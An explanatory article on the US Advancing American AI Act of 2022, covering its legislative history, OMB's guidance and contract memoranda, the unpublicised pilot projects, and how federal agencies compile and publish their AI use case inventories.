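# The Advancing American AI Act: the 2022 US law on how federal agencies use, buy and report AI

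## What the Act requires and how it became law

The Advancing American AI Act is a United States statute on how federal agencies use, buy and report artificial intelligence. President Biden signed it on 23 December 2022 as sections 7221 to 7228 of that year's defense authorization act, Public Law 117-263. Although it is part of a defense law, it mostly concerns civilian government. The Act requires each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI use cases and publish it as far as the law allows. An AI use case is a specific situation in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work.

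Most of the remaining duties fall on the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies. The director must consider certain sources when writing guidance on AI, develop a way to ensure that AI contracts meet set terms, and start four pilot projects. The Department of Homeland Security also has a few duties. The Act places none on private companies and affects them only through their contracts with agencies.

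The Act's official text appears in the U.S. Code as a note to *Responsibility of Director*, a section of title 40 on the OMB director's role in information technology. It opens with four purposes, all about getting more AI into government. The purposes mention privacy, civil rights and civil liberties once, as values the new technology should align with. The Act's protections are in its operative sections.

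### Whom and what it covers

The Act uses the definition of "agency" in section 3502 of title 44, part of the federal paperwork law. This definition covers the executive and military departments, government corporations, the Executive Office of the President and independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, government-owned facilities that contractors run, and the local governments of the US territories and Washington, D.C.

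The Act uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 238(g) of the 2019 defense authorization act. A technology qualifies if it meets any one of five descriptions: systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data; systems that solve tasks calling for human-like perception or planning; systems built to think or act like a human; systems built to act rationally; and sets of techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task. The definition is so broad that even a simple statistical model that sorts incoming mail can qualify.

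The Act adds its own definition of "artificial intelligence system", which covers any software, tool or data system that runs wholly or partly on AI, whether it stands alone or is part of a larger system. The definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system".

That exclusion applies only to the term "artificial intelligence system", which the contract provisions use but the inventory section does not. Section 7225 instead calls for an inventory of "artificial intelligence use cases", a term the Act does not define. Read literally, the inventory requirement has no exception for the AI in a word processor, so OMB has had to set the limits in its reporting rules. This gap mattered little in 2022 but matters more now that ordinary office software comes with generative AI built in.

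The Act has two exemptions. Section 7225(d) exempts the Defense Department only from the inventory section, so the contract provisions can still apply to defense purchases. Section 7228 exempts every element of the intelligence community from the whole Act. Some of those elements are offices inside civilian departments. For example, the State Department's intelligence bureau need not list its AI uses, although the rest of the department must.

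### The order and the statute behind it

The Act builds on two measures from December 2020. One was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on December 3. It set nine principles for AI in civilian agencies, such as that it be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, and created the inventories. The Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' technology chiefs, had 60 days to settle a format. Agencies then had 180 days to compile a first inventory and had to prepare one every year after that. They had to share each inventory with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it and publish it within 120. They also had to check whether the AI they already used complied with the order, and fix or retire any that didn't.

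The AI in Government Act followed on 27 December 2020. Its section 104(a) gave OMB 270 days, until 23 September 2021, to send agencies a memorandum on acquiring and using AI, removing barriers to its use, and finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then had 180 days to post a plan for complying, or a written statement that it neither used AI nor expected to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years. The memorandum was more than a year late when Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, and OMB did not issue it until March 2024, as M-24-10. Section 7224(a) of the Act lists what OMB's director must consider when developing this guidance, but sets no new deadline.

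Executive Order 13960 already required agencies to inventory their AI uses when the Act became law in 2022. The Act made that duty harder to undo, because a president can revoke an executive order alone, as President Trump did with his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025, while repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. That protection has not yet been needed, since no president has revoked Executive Order 13960, and OMB was still citing it beside the Act in 2025.

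The differences in scope have had more practical effect. The order covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" use cases. Section 7225 does not limit inventories this way, and agencies can withhold information as sensitive only when they share or publish an inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) therefore requires agencies to certify every year, to OMB and the public, the existence of use cases they need not report individually, citing "statutory obligations" that rule out omitting them entirely. The order also exempts independent regulatory agencies, research and development, AI in national security systems, and AI embedded in common commercial products. The Act's inventory section contains none of these exemptions.

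In other ways the statute is weaker than the order. It does not repeat the duty to fix or retire AI that fails the principles. It expires after five years, whereas the order has no end date. It also applies to agencies indirectly, since the OMB director "shall require the head of each agency" to keep an inventory. An agency's duties in a given year therefore depend heavily on OMB's instructions.

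### From S. 1353 to the defense act

Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill as S. 1353 on 22 April 2021. Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Portman was its senior Republican. On 12 May the committee ordered the bill reported to the full Senate with a substitute text, according to the history in LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act*. The bill then went seventeen months without a floor vote.

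The bill became law as part of the annual defense authorization, to which members of Congress attach many other measures. On 11 October 2022 Senator Jack Reed submitted an amendment to the Senate's defense bill on behalf of Peters and Portman. The Congressional Record (2022) prints the full amendment, which contained the Act as sections 5221 to 5228 alongside bills on global catastrophic risk, satellite cybersecurity and electric vehicles in the federal fleet. The Senate did not adopt the amendment that day. The text instead went into H.R. 7776, the final defense bill, which the House passed on 8 December and the Senate on 15 December. Congress Docket's *Advancing American AI Act* therefore marks S. 1353, the standalone bill that died in the Senate, as "incorporated".

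The committee's report, S. Rept. 117-270, came out on 19 December, four days after the Senate's vote and eleven days after the House's. The catalogue entry for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advancing American AI Act* (2023) confirms the date and that the report accompanies S. 1353, not the defense bill. Neither chamber had the published report when it voted, which matters when citing it as evidence of what Congress meant.

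The bill changed considerably before it became law. As introduced, it required OMB to issue a memorandum on how each agency should publish information about its use of AI, according to the summary in Bill Sponsor's *Advancing American AI Act*. The enacted text requires agencies to maintain, share and publish an inventory of their current and planned AI uses. The number of new use cases to be piloted changed from at least five to exactly four. Responsibility for aligning AI contracts with guidance moved from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy and the Chief Acquisition Officers Council to the OMB director. The reported print, the U.S. Senate's *Advancing American AI Act* (2022), shows that the committee's substitute was a complete rewrite, striking out everything after the enacting clause.

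The inventory section had its final wording by October 2022, but other sections changed before enactment. The October text required OMB to consider input from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, among others. The enacted text drops the board from that list and adds the head of the General Services Administration (the government's central purchasing agency), academics and industry experts, though OMB may still consult the board under a catch-all clause. Late edits to the pilot provisions added a focus on fraud and improper payments, and a requirement that agencies use privacy-preserving techniques "when feasible".

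The Advancing American AI Innovation Act is a separate bill with a similar name. It proposed a Defense Department pilot on AI data libraries, and Senator Jacky Rosen's office announced it in *Rosen, Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

### The contract provisions and the GOOD AI Act

Section 7224(d), on contracts, comes largely from another Peters and Portman bill. They introduced S. 3035, the Government Ownership and Oversight of Data in Artificial Intelligence Act, or GOOD AI Act, on 21 October 2021, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved it by voice vote on 3 November. The committee explained its reasons in a February 2022 report, *GOOD AI Act of 2021*. Some contractors were reportedly copying data they handled for federal agencies into their own databases. Contracts for AI services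 generally lacked the clauses that protected government data and systems in cybersecurity contracts. A committee press release singled out facial recognition as a technology where careless handling had compromised Americans' information.

Section 7224(d) repeats much of the U.S. Senate's *GOOD AI Act of 2021* (2022) nearly word for word, including the word "hygiene" in the heading. It requires AI contracts to align with OMB's guidance, protect privacy and civil rights, and settle who owns and secures the data a contractor handles.

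The changes mostly loosen the GOOD AI Act's provisions, making section 7224(d) a good deal easier to satisfy if OMB wanted to do the minimum. The introduced bill required the director to "implement a means" of ensuring these things, which became "develop an initial means" in the enacted text. Contracts were to include "requirements" for securing training data and algorithms against tampering, but the Act calls only for "considerations". The bill also gave the director 45 days to establish a named working group, whereas the Act leaves the group unnamed and sets no date. The lifespan fell from ten years to five. However, Congress added a duty to consult the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Energy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Director of National Intelligence on security.

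### The duties and their dates

Nearly every deadline runs from enactment on 23 December 2022. In the table, "shall" marks a requirement, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional provisions.

| Section | Who must act | What is owed | Force | Deadline | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7224(a) | OMB director | Consider listed reports, principles and outside input when developing the section 104(a) guidance | Shall | None of its own | None |
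| 7224(b)(1) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Issue department policies on acquiring and using AI and on its risks | Shall | 21 June 2023 | None |
| 7224(b)(2) | Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights officers | Report to Congress on extra staff or money needed | Shall | 21 June 2023 | None |
| 7224(c) | Homeland Security's inspector general (its independent auditor) | Identify AI training and investments the office needs | Shall | 21 June 2023 | None |
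| 7224(d)(1) | OMB director, with a working group | Develop an initial means of ensuring that AI contracts meet the listed terms | Shall | 23 December 2023 | 23 December 2027 |
| 7224(d)(3) | OMB director | Update that means | Shall | 23 December 2024, then at least every two years | 23 December 2027 |
| 7224(d)(4) | OMB director | Brief congressional committees on contracts | Shall | 23 March 2023, then quarterly until first implementation, then yearly | 23 December 2027 |
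| 7225(a) | OMB director, who must require it of agency heads | Prepare, maintain, share and publish inventories | Shall | 21 February 2023, then continuously | 23 December 2027, counting five years from enactment |
| 7225(b) | OMB director | Have a host create a central online directory of use cases | Encouraged | None | None |
| 7225(c) | Interagency councils | Coordinate the sharing of inventories | May | None | None |
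| 7226(a) | OMB director | Identify four new AI use cases for pilots | Shall | 19 September 2023 | 23 December 2027 |
| 7226(b)(2) | OMB director, with agencies | Ensure that the four pilots start | Shall | 23 December 2023 | 23 December 2027 |
| 7226(b)(7) | OMB director, with agencies | Establish a working AI capability in each pilot | Shall | 23 December 2025 | 23 December 2027 |
| 7226(c) | OMB director | Brief congressional committees on the pilots | Shall | Between 19 September and 23 December 2023, then yearly for four years | 23 December 2027 |
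| 7227(c) | General Services Administration | Pilot commercial tools for managing supply chain risk | Encouraged | None | None |

Section 7227 also amends two older purchasing laws, and neither amendment mentions AI. According to the full text in AGORA's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, one amendment raises the contract ceiling in a pilot program for buying innovative commercial products from $10 million to $25 million and extends the program to 2027. The other extended, to 30 September 2024, Homeland Security's power to fund research and prototypes outside the ordinary procurement rules.

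The Act sets no penalty for missing a deadline, appropriates no money, and assigns no outside auditor to check the inventories. It relies for oversight on OMB's briefings to the Senate committee that wrote the bill and to the House committees on oversight and on homeland security. The Act does not require OMB to publish what it tells them.

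## How the budget office carried out its duties on guidance, contracts and pilots

OMB has issued the guidance and contract instructions the Act calls for, though both came late. It does not appear to have published anything identifying the four pilot projects. Readers can check the guidance and instructions directly, because each OMB memorandum has a number, a date and legal citations. The briefings to Congress are harder to check because the Act lets OMB give them in private.

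### Guidance on using AI

Section 7224(a) only adds sources for OMB's director to consider when writing the guidance already required by the AI in Government Act: an April 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the principles in Executive Order 13960, and the views of the General Services Administration, interagency councils, privacy and civil rights experts, academics and industry.

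The AI in Government Act also required OMB to publish a draft for comment by June 2021. OMB published one on 1 November 2023 and received 208 written submissions by 5 December, according to its response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, two and a half years after its legal deadline. OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten weeks after President Trump ordered a revision. The next update is due by 3 April 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a list of federal AI requirements from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

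It is hard to check whether OMB considered what the Act told it to, because the Act does not require it to record what it considered. M-24-10 cites section 7224(a) in a footnote, and the comment period is decent evidence of outside input. There is less evidence for M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It cites Executive Order 13960 repeatedly but mentions neither the commission's report nor any outside consultation, though this doesn't prove OMB ignored them.

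Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, signed the earlier memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer, a senior official responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks. Vought kept the post and most of the structure around it but loosened some terms. "Large agencies" in the table are those listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act.

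| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier uses | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Chief AI officer | Within 60 days; at least grade GS-15 outside the large agencies | Within 60 days; at least grade GS-14 outside the large agencies |
| AI governance board in large agencies | Within 60 days; meets at least twice a year | Within 90 days; no set frequency |
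| Minimum practices for riskier uses | Nine, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Small trials of AI | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

Under both memoranda, an agency whose AI falls into a riskier category must follow the minimum practices, obtain a waiver or stop using the AI. The nine general practices in M-24-10 included an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions, an independent evaluation and a human review at least once a year. Six additional practices applied to rights-impacting AI. Among other things, agencies had to check whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, notify people when its use led to a decision against them, and let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable.

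The seven practices in M-25-21 are testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. Independent review is now part of the impact assessment. The opt-out and the notice of adverse decisions are no longer required. Checking for disparities between groups is no longer a separate practice, but the assessment must still cover effects on civil rights and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination. Vought also added a cost analysis and a signature from the official who accepts the risk. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so people cannot use it to enforce these practices themselves.

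The rules on waivers barely changed. Under both memoranda, a chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The standard has the same wording in each memorandum, so Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, is mistaken in describing the 2025 version as more permissive. M-24-10 already required publication of waivers, so the Brookings commentary *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) is mistaken in treating it as new. The rules were loosened instead by the exemption for small trials, which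 Langevin also points out.

### When AI counts as high-impact

M-24-10 defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization that has a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It defined safety-impacting AI as AI whose output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

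M-25-21 merges the two into high-impact AI. The output must be a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
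- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

The new definition no longer lists the environment. It is broader in one respect, because the decision no longer has to concern a specific person or organization.

The definitions therefore included the phrase "principal basis" all along, but M-25-21 changed the test for uses that OMB presumes to be risky. Each memorandum lists such uses, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. M-24-10 presumed a listed use to be risky if the AI served to "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while M-25-21 does so only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision or action. M-25-21 also dropped some uses from the list, such as protecting the integrity of elections, detecting emotions and catching students who cheat.

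A caseworker might weigh an AI-generated fraud score together with several other documents. If the score significantly influenced the outcome, M-24-10 presumed the use to be rights-impacting. To remove it from that category, the chief AI officer personally had to determine, based on a documented risk assessment, that it did not belong there, and report the determination to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, the use is not high-impact if the agency concludes that the score was not a principal basis for the decision. If the use is on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, an "appropriate agency official" documents that conclusion and notifies the chief AI officer, who must give OMB the documentation on request.

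There is a reasonable case for the narrower test. A cautious agency lawyer could apply "significantly influence" to most of the tools an official consults. The old presumption also covered some uses that did not meet the definitions behind it, and agencies had to produce paperwork to show this. The administration thought such burdens were slowing adoption. The White House (2025) announcement of the new policies quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

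The objection is that the presumption is now much less useful. A presumption helps most in borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the official or the software actually made the decision. Agencies must now answer that question before they can rely on the presumption, and they have a stake in the answer. Langevin expects agencies to use their discretion unevenly because their staff and expertise differ so much.

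The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applies this test to hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Résumé screening is on OMB's list, but OPM considers it typically not high-impact if an official reviews the whole application, would reach the same result from the source documents, and uses those documents to justify the decision. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the hiring agency must treat the use as high-impact. Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", and adds that human oversight does not by itself exempt a system. OPM consulted OMB on these views, but they are not OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails in any conflict.

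These conditions are sensible but hard to enforce. An official who reads every application in full saves little time by using an AI summary. Officials who use the tool to save time are therefore tempted to skip the review that keeps it out of the high-impact category.

### GAO's findings on privacy

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 26 March, compares OMB's government-wide AI guidance with the concerns of privacy specialists. GAO convened 12 experts for a three-day virtual panel, which identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO set aside three that OMB guidance could not reasonably be expected to address, such as those that would need new legislation. It then rated the guidance, as of January 2026, on the other ten.

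GAO found that the guidance fully addressed only two of the ten issues: the need for a workforce with better skills, and the ability to expand AI quickly with privacy protections in place. It addressed the other eight partly or not at all. The guidance also does not specify the known types of privacy risk that agencies should consider when setting policy, such as AI revealing sensitive information from raw data. GAO recommended that OMB close these gaps by issuing new guidance or by having agencies share what works, for instance in the Chief AI Officer Council. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

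GAO assessed the guidance against its experts' list, but section 7224(a) only requires OMB to consider the views of privacy experts. The finding is therefore evidence that the guidance is incomplete, and does not establish that OMB broke the law.

### Contract terms

Section 7224(d) gave OMB until 23 December 2023 to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that AI contracts follow its guidance and address privacy, civil rights, data ownership and the security of training data and algorithms. OMB missed the deadline. M-24-10, issued three months later, says that OMB "will also develop an initial means" of aligning contracts with the guidance. The memorandum includes advice on buying AI, but the accompanying footnote cites only section 7224(d)(1)(B), a catch-all for other privacy and data concerns.

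OMB first claimed to carry out the main duty in *M-24-18* (2024), which cites section 7224(d)(1) in its first footnote. OMB issued the memorandum in September 2024, nine months late, and released it publicly on 3 October. It required agencies to create or update their purchasing policies to reflect the new rules on AI, and to involve officials from different specialties in each purchase. OMB says in the memorandum that it consulted other agencies throughout, as the Act requires. The government bought more than $100 billion of information technology in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

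OMB then had to issue an update by 23 December 2024. It replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), in April 2025, just over three months late. OMB again ties the memorandum to section 7224(d)(1) in the scope section. The next update is due by 23 December 2026. OMB issued M-25-22 within the two years before that deadline, so it can reasonably argue that it has already met it.

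According to Brookings, M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, with small exceptions for defense and intelligence purchases. On data ownership, it bars vendors from using non-public government data to train their commercial models unless the agency explicitly agrees, whereas M-24-10 had only advised agencies to consider such terms. M-25-22 also urges agencies to buy AI made in the United States, and it gave the General Services Administration 200 days to build an online collection of sample contract language and other tools. According to GAO, agencies must have processes to ensure that AI purchases involving personally identifiable information comply with existing privacy rules.

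These memoranda bind agencies, not contractors. Brookings points out that holding a vendor to them typically requires a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, or in an agency's own rules. Congress worded section 7224(d) loosely, so a memorandum that sets out what agencies should put in their contracts probably counts as "an initial means". Confirming that the contracts include those terms would require reading the contracts.

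OMB issued M-26-04, its December 2025 memorandum on contract terms for AI models, in response to Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires the large language models that agencies buy to prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to GAO, it called for OMB guidance by 20 November 2025. The guidance was to let vendors show openness about a model's ideological judgments by disclosing material such as its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under) and, where practicable, to avoid requiring disclosure of its weights (its numerical parameters). OMB may count M-26-04 as another update under section 7224(d), since it adds to what AI contracts must contain, but the executive order would have required it even without the Act.

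OMB also had to brief three congressional committees every quarter on the contract work, and about seven briefings were due by the time M-24-18 appeared. GAO lists this duty but does not record whether any briefing took place.

### The four pilots

Section 7226 is the most detailed part of the Act, but there is the least public evidence of how it was carried out. OMB had until 19 September 2023 to identify four new uses of AI that linked separate stores of data inside and outside agencies. At least one had to concern supply chains and logistics, such as predicting demand for medical supplies. Another had to concern agencies' returns on investment or mission problems, such as fraud and improper payments. OMB then had until 23 December 2023 to start piloting them with commercially available technology, working with agencies such as the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service.

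The Act also required agencies running the pilots to plan for a system that fails to perform as designed, for poor training data and for manipulation. Where feasible, they had to use privacy-preserving techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without pooling it. By 23 December 2025, each pilot was to have a working capability that takes in data continuously, updates its models in near real time as far as possible, and largely eliminates manual data cleaning.

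No public record appears to show that OMB named the four uses, started the pilots or briefed Congress on them. Neither M-24-10's footnote on the Act nor M-25-21 cites section 7226. In September 2025 GAO listed the working capabilities and the yearly briefings among OMB's current duties but did not name a pilot. This is weak evidence that no pilots took place, because GAO was listing requirements and not checking whether agencies had met them. OMB officials declined to meet with GAO for the report, and OMB did not respond to GAO's request for comments.

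The public record does not show whether OMB met or breached the duty. The Act requires OMB to brief committees but not to publish anything, and agencies could be running the pilots under names that do not mention section 7226. Someone who needs a firm answer would have to ask OMB or one of the three committees.

### Homeland Security and the purchasing powers

Section 7224(b) required the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue policies on acquiring and using AI by 21 June 2023, giving full consideration to privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and security against misuse. The department issued Policy Statement 139-06, which covers how its components acquire and use AI, in August 2023, several weeks late.

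Under section 7224(c), the department's inspector general had until the same date to identify the training and investments its staff needed to understand AI systems, how to audit them, and how the office was using AI in audits and investigations. The Act does not require the inspector general to publish the results or send them to Congress, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so.

The purchasing powers in section 7227 took effect without any action by OMB. Under the Act, the pilot program for innovative commercial products remains open until 2027 and has a $25 million ceiling. The Act's text in AGORA defines "innovative" broadly, as any new technology, process or method, or any new application of an existing one.

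The amendment on Homeland Security's research and prototype funding also tied the department's prototype projects to the Defense Department's equivalent authority. It extended the funding power only until 30 September 2024. Any agreement made under this power since then depends on a later extension by Congress. A contracting officer should confirm that extension in section 391 of title 6 of the U.S. Code before relying on it.

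## How an agency compiles and publishes its inventory

Section 7225 requires agencies to keep an inventory but leaves most of the details to OMB, which sets them out in yearly instructions. The newest public instructions cover the 2025 inventory. As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for 2026, though agencies may have received some privately. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reported that OMB initially circulated the 2025 instructions inside the government without publishing them. They have since become public, and OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, a GitHub page, now directs readers to a folder of reporting instructions.

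An agency must keep its inventory current even if it has no instructions newer than those from 2025. The Act's duty is continuous, and OMB tells agencies in M-25-21 to continue updating their inventories every year. The 2025 instructions are the best available guide.

### Finding the use cases

An agency's inventory lists uses of AI rather than products. If an agency buys one chatbot and three offices use it for three different purposes, it may have three use cases. The agency can therefore start from a list of its software, but that list alone is not enough to compile the inventory.

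OMB does not prescribe how agencies should search for their AI uses. The reporting form covers vendors, security authorizations and privacy assessments, so the offices that keep those records are sensible places to begin. Their records will miss some uses, such as AI that a vendor adds to software the agency already owns or tasks that employees find for a general chatbot on their own. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* raises the second problem. To find these uses, someone has to ask each office what it does with AI tools.

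The official must then decide whether each tool is AI. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) added notes to the statutory definition. Under these notes, a system can qualify as AI however simple it is, and even if humans oversee it. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify, nor does robotic process automation, which repeats set steps such as copying data between forms. The 2025 instructions refer agencies to the technical notes in M-25-21 instead of printing them. In both years OMB told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure.

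An agency must report a use case at any of four stages:

- pre-deployment, when the agency is developing or acquiring the AI
- pilot, when it is running a limited test
- deployed, when it has authorized the AI for its work or is using it
- retired, when a use in the previous year's inventory has since stopped

The inventory requirement applies equally to AI that an agency builds, buys or has a contractor run on its behalf, and to standalone AI and AI inside a larger system.

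These stages leave two small gaps. The Act covers "planned uses", and the 2024 instructions counted a use as planned once an agency had committed resources or approved a formal plan. The 2025 definition starts at development or acquisition, so a project with a budget but no work under way could go unlisted. A trial that starts and ends between two inventories could also be left out, because only a use that appeared in an earlier inventory can be listed as "retired". An agency that follows the advice to err on the side of inclusion would list both.

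### Research and national security

OMB excludes from the inventory AI that is a component of a national security system, AI within the intelligence community, and AI used to carry out basic or applied research. FedScoop reports that agencies have been confused about what research to include, and that some year-to-year changes in the inventories reflect only better reporting.

Under the 2025 instructions, an agency must report AI research if the research aims to develop a particular AI application for agency use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision or outcome about individuals, or if the agency has approved an agreement to move the AI into its operations.

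The 2024 instructions excluded "research and development" as a whole and contained only the last two conditions. Under them, an agency laboratory building a tool for the agency's own inspectors could wait to list the project until someone approved the handover. Now it must list the project from the start. The second condition also uses the broader "significantly influence" test that OMB dropped from its presumptions about risky AI in 2025. An experimental system can therefore belong in the inventory even if its output is not a principal basis for any decision, as it would have to be for the system to count as high-impact.

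### Common commercial uses

The biggest change in 2025 was a shorter way to report everyday software. OMB listed 20 common uses that an agency can certify collectively, reporting each one once even if many offices share it. The 2024 instructions didn't offer this option, although the form included a question about whether a use relied solely on commercial or free products.

| Area of work | Uses an agency may report collectively |
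|---|---|
| Writing and analysis | Drafting documents; improving writing; summarizing long reports; AI tools in word processors; charting data |
| Meetings and time | Scheduling internal meetings and reminders; tracking time; transcribing or summarizing virtual meetings and interviews |
| Requests and messages | Sorting incoming email; sorting help desk tickets |
| Public affairs and news | Editing images and video; managing social media posts; selecting news articles |
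| Information technology | Generating code; searching agency information; managing security controls; unlocking devices by face recognition |
| Travel and supplies | Planning routes; booking accommodation; cataloging items in a storage room |

An agency must still report a high-impact use individually. The list of uses that can be reported collectively describes tasks, so whether a use qualifies depends on what the agency does with the product. An office can collectively report its use of a chatbot to summarize long reports, but using the same chatbot to recommend which grant applicants should get money is not on the list and needs its own entry.

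The collective list includes AI tools in word processors and AI-driven map applications, even though the Act gives both as examples of common products that fall outside its definition of an AI system. OMB considers it impracticable for agencies to report on every such product individually, but believes the statute does not let them omit these products entirely.

OMB's reading is probably better, because the inventory section does not use the term to which the exclusion applies. Congress used that term in the contract provisions, which suggests that it chose its words deliberately. It also could have copied the exemption for such products from Executive Order 13960, but did not.

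The opposite reading has some merit. A use case is naturally a use of some system, and Congress had no obvious reason to exclude word processors from one part of a short law but count them in another. Still, this argument relies on guessing at a purpose the text does not state. Collective reporting is a reasonable way to follow the literal wording, since the Act does not say how detailed an inventory must be.

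OMB is less careful about the statute when it exempts research and civilian departments' national security systems. Those exemptions come from the executive order, not the Act. If the Act prevents OMB from leaving out a word processor, it is not obvious why OMB may leave out a research model. OMB could answer that Congress let the director set limits by leaving "use case" undefined, but the same reasoning would let OMB leave out word processors.

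### Filling in the form

For each entry, the agency decides whether the use is high-impact and then completes the form. The 2025 version has 23 general fields, though not all apply to every use. They cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits and outputs, its stage, its start date, the vendor, the data used to train or test it, and whether it involves personal information. The agency must also link to any published privacy assessment and open source code.

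A fully deployed high-impact use has nine more fields. The agency must report on:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- the potential impacts and how the agency identified them
- independent review
- monitoring
- operator training
- a fail-safe to limit serious harm
- an appeal process
- feedback from users and the public

A high-impact use that is still a pilot does not have to answer these questions.

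The 2025 form is shorter than the previous one. According to FedScoop's comparison, OMB removed contract identification numbers, which had helped outsiders see how agencies bought their AI, but added a prompt for the vendor's name. For the riskier uses, agencies no longer report whether people are notified of the AI, whether they can opt out, whether the AI can act without human involvement, or what the agency has done about differences in performance between demographic groups. The form still asks which demographic variables a model uses, so readers may learn that a model uses age but not whether it works worse for older people.

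Each use case also needs an identifier. OMB's one firm rule about identifiers is that an agency must never reassign a retired use's identifier. A retired use has to appear in only one inventory before the agency can drop it, so the agency needs a permanent register that includes old entries. In 2024 agencies had to keep retired uses in the inventory and mark them as no longer in use.

OMB does not explain what to do when a use changes. Since a use case is a scenario, a new vendor or an updated model should not by itself require a new identifier. A new purpose probably should require one, for example when a tool that sorted applications starts recommending which to reject. Agencies that split or merge entries would benefit from recording which old identifiers correspond to the new ones.

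Agencies may delete the identifier column from the version they publish, so readers have to match entries by name. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image recognition service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. Without a stable public identifier and a note on what happened, a reader cannot tell whether an agency stopped using a tool, renamed the entry or decided it no longer had to report it.

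### Sending and publishing the inventory

OMB's internal instructions of 27 June 2025 gave agencies until 4 November to submit their inventories and until 2 December to publish them. The first date fell during the government shutdown, and OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December 2025 and 28 January 2026. The deadline for the 2024 inventory was 16 December 2024.

Agencies send OMB the individual entries and certify the common commercial uses through an online form. They then publish both lists on the AI pages of their websites, with the individual entries in CSV, a plain spreadsheet format that software can read easily. OMB directs them to write in plain language and explain acronyms. An agency that uses no AI must email OMB and post a notice stating that.

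The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a typical example. Its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) has separate files for individual and consolidated uses. The agency first released the files on 10 February, about two weeks after the deadline, and posted newer versions of the individual list in April and May. OMB encourages such updates throughout the year and requires them when they are needed to show compliance with the safeguards for high-impact AI due on 3 April 2026.

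Waivers follow a separate schedule from the inventory. An agency must report to OMB within 30 days when its chief AI officer grants or revokes a waiver, and agencies had until 3 April 2026 to publish summaries of their waivers. The Defense Department must follow these rules too, although it does not have to submit an inventory.

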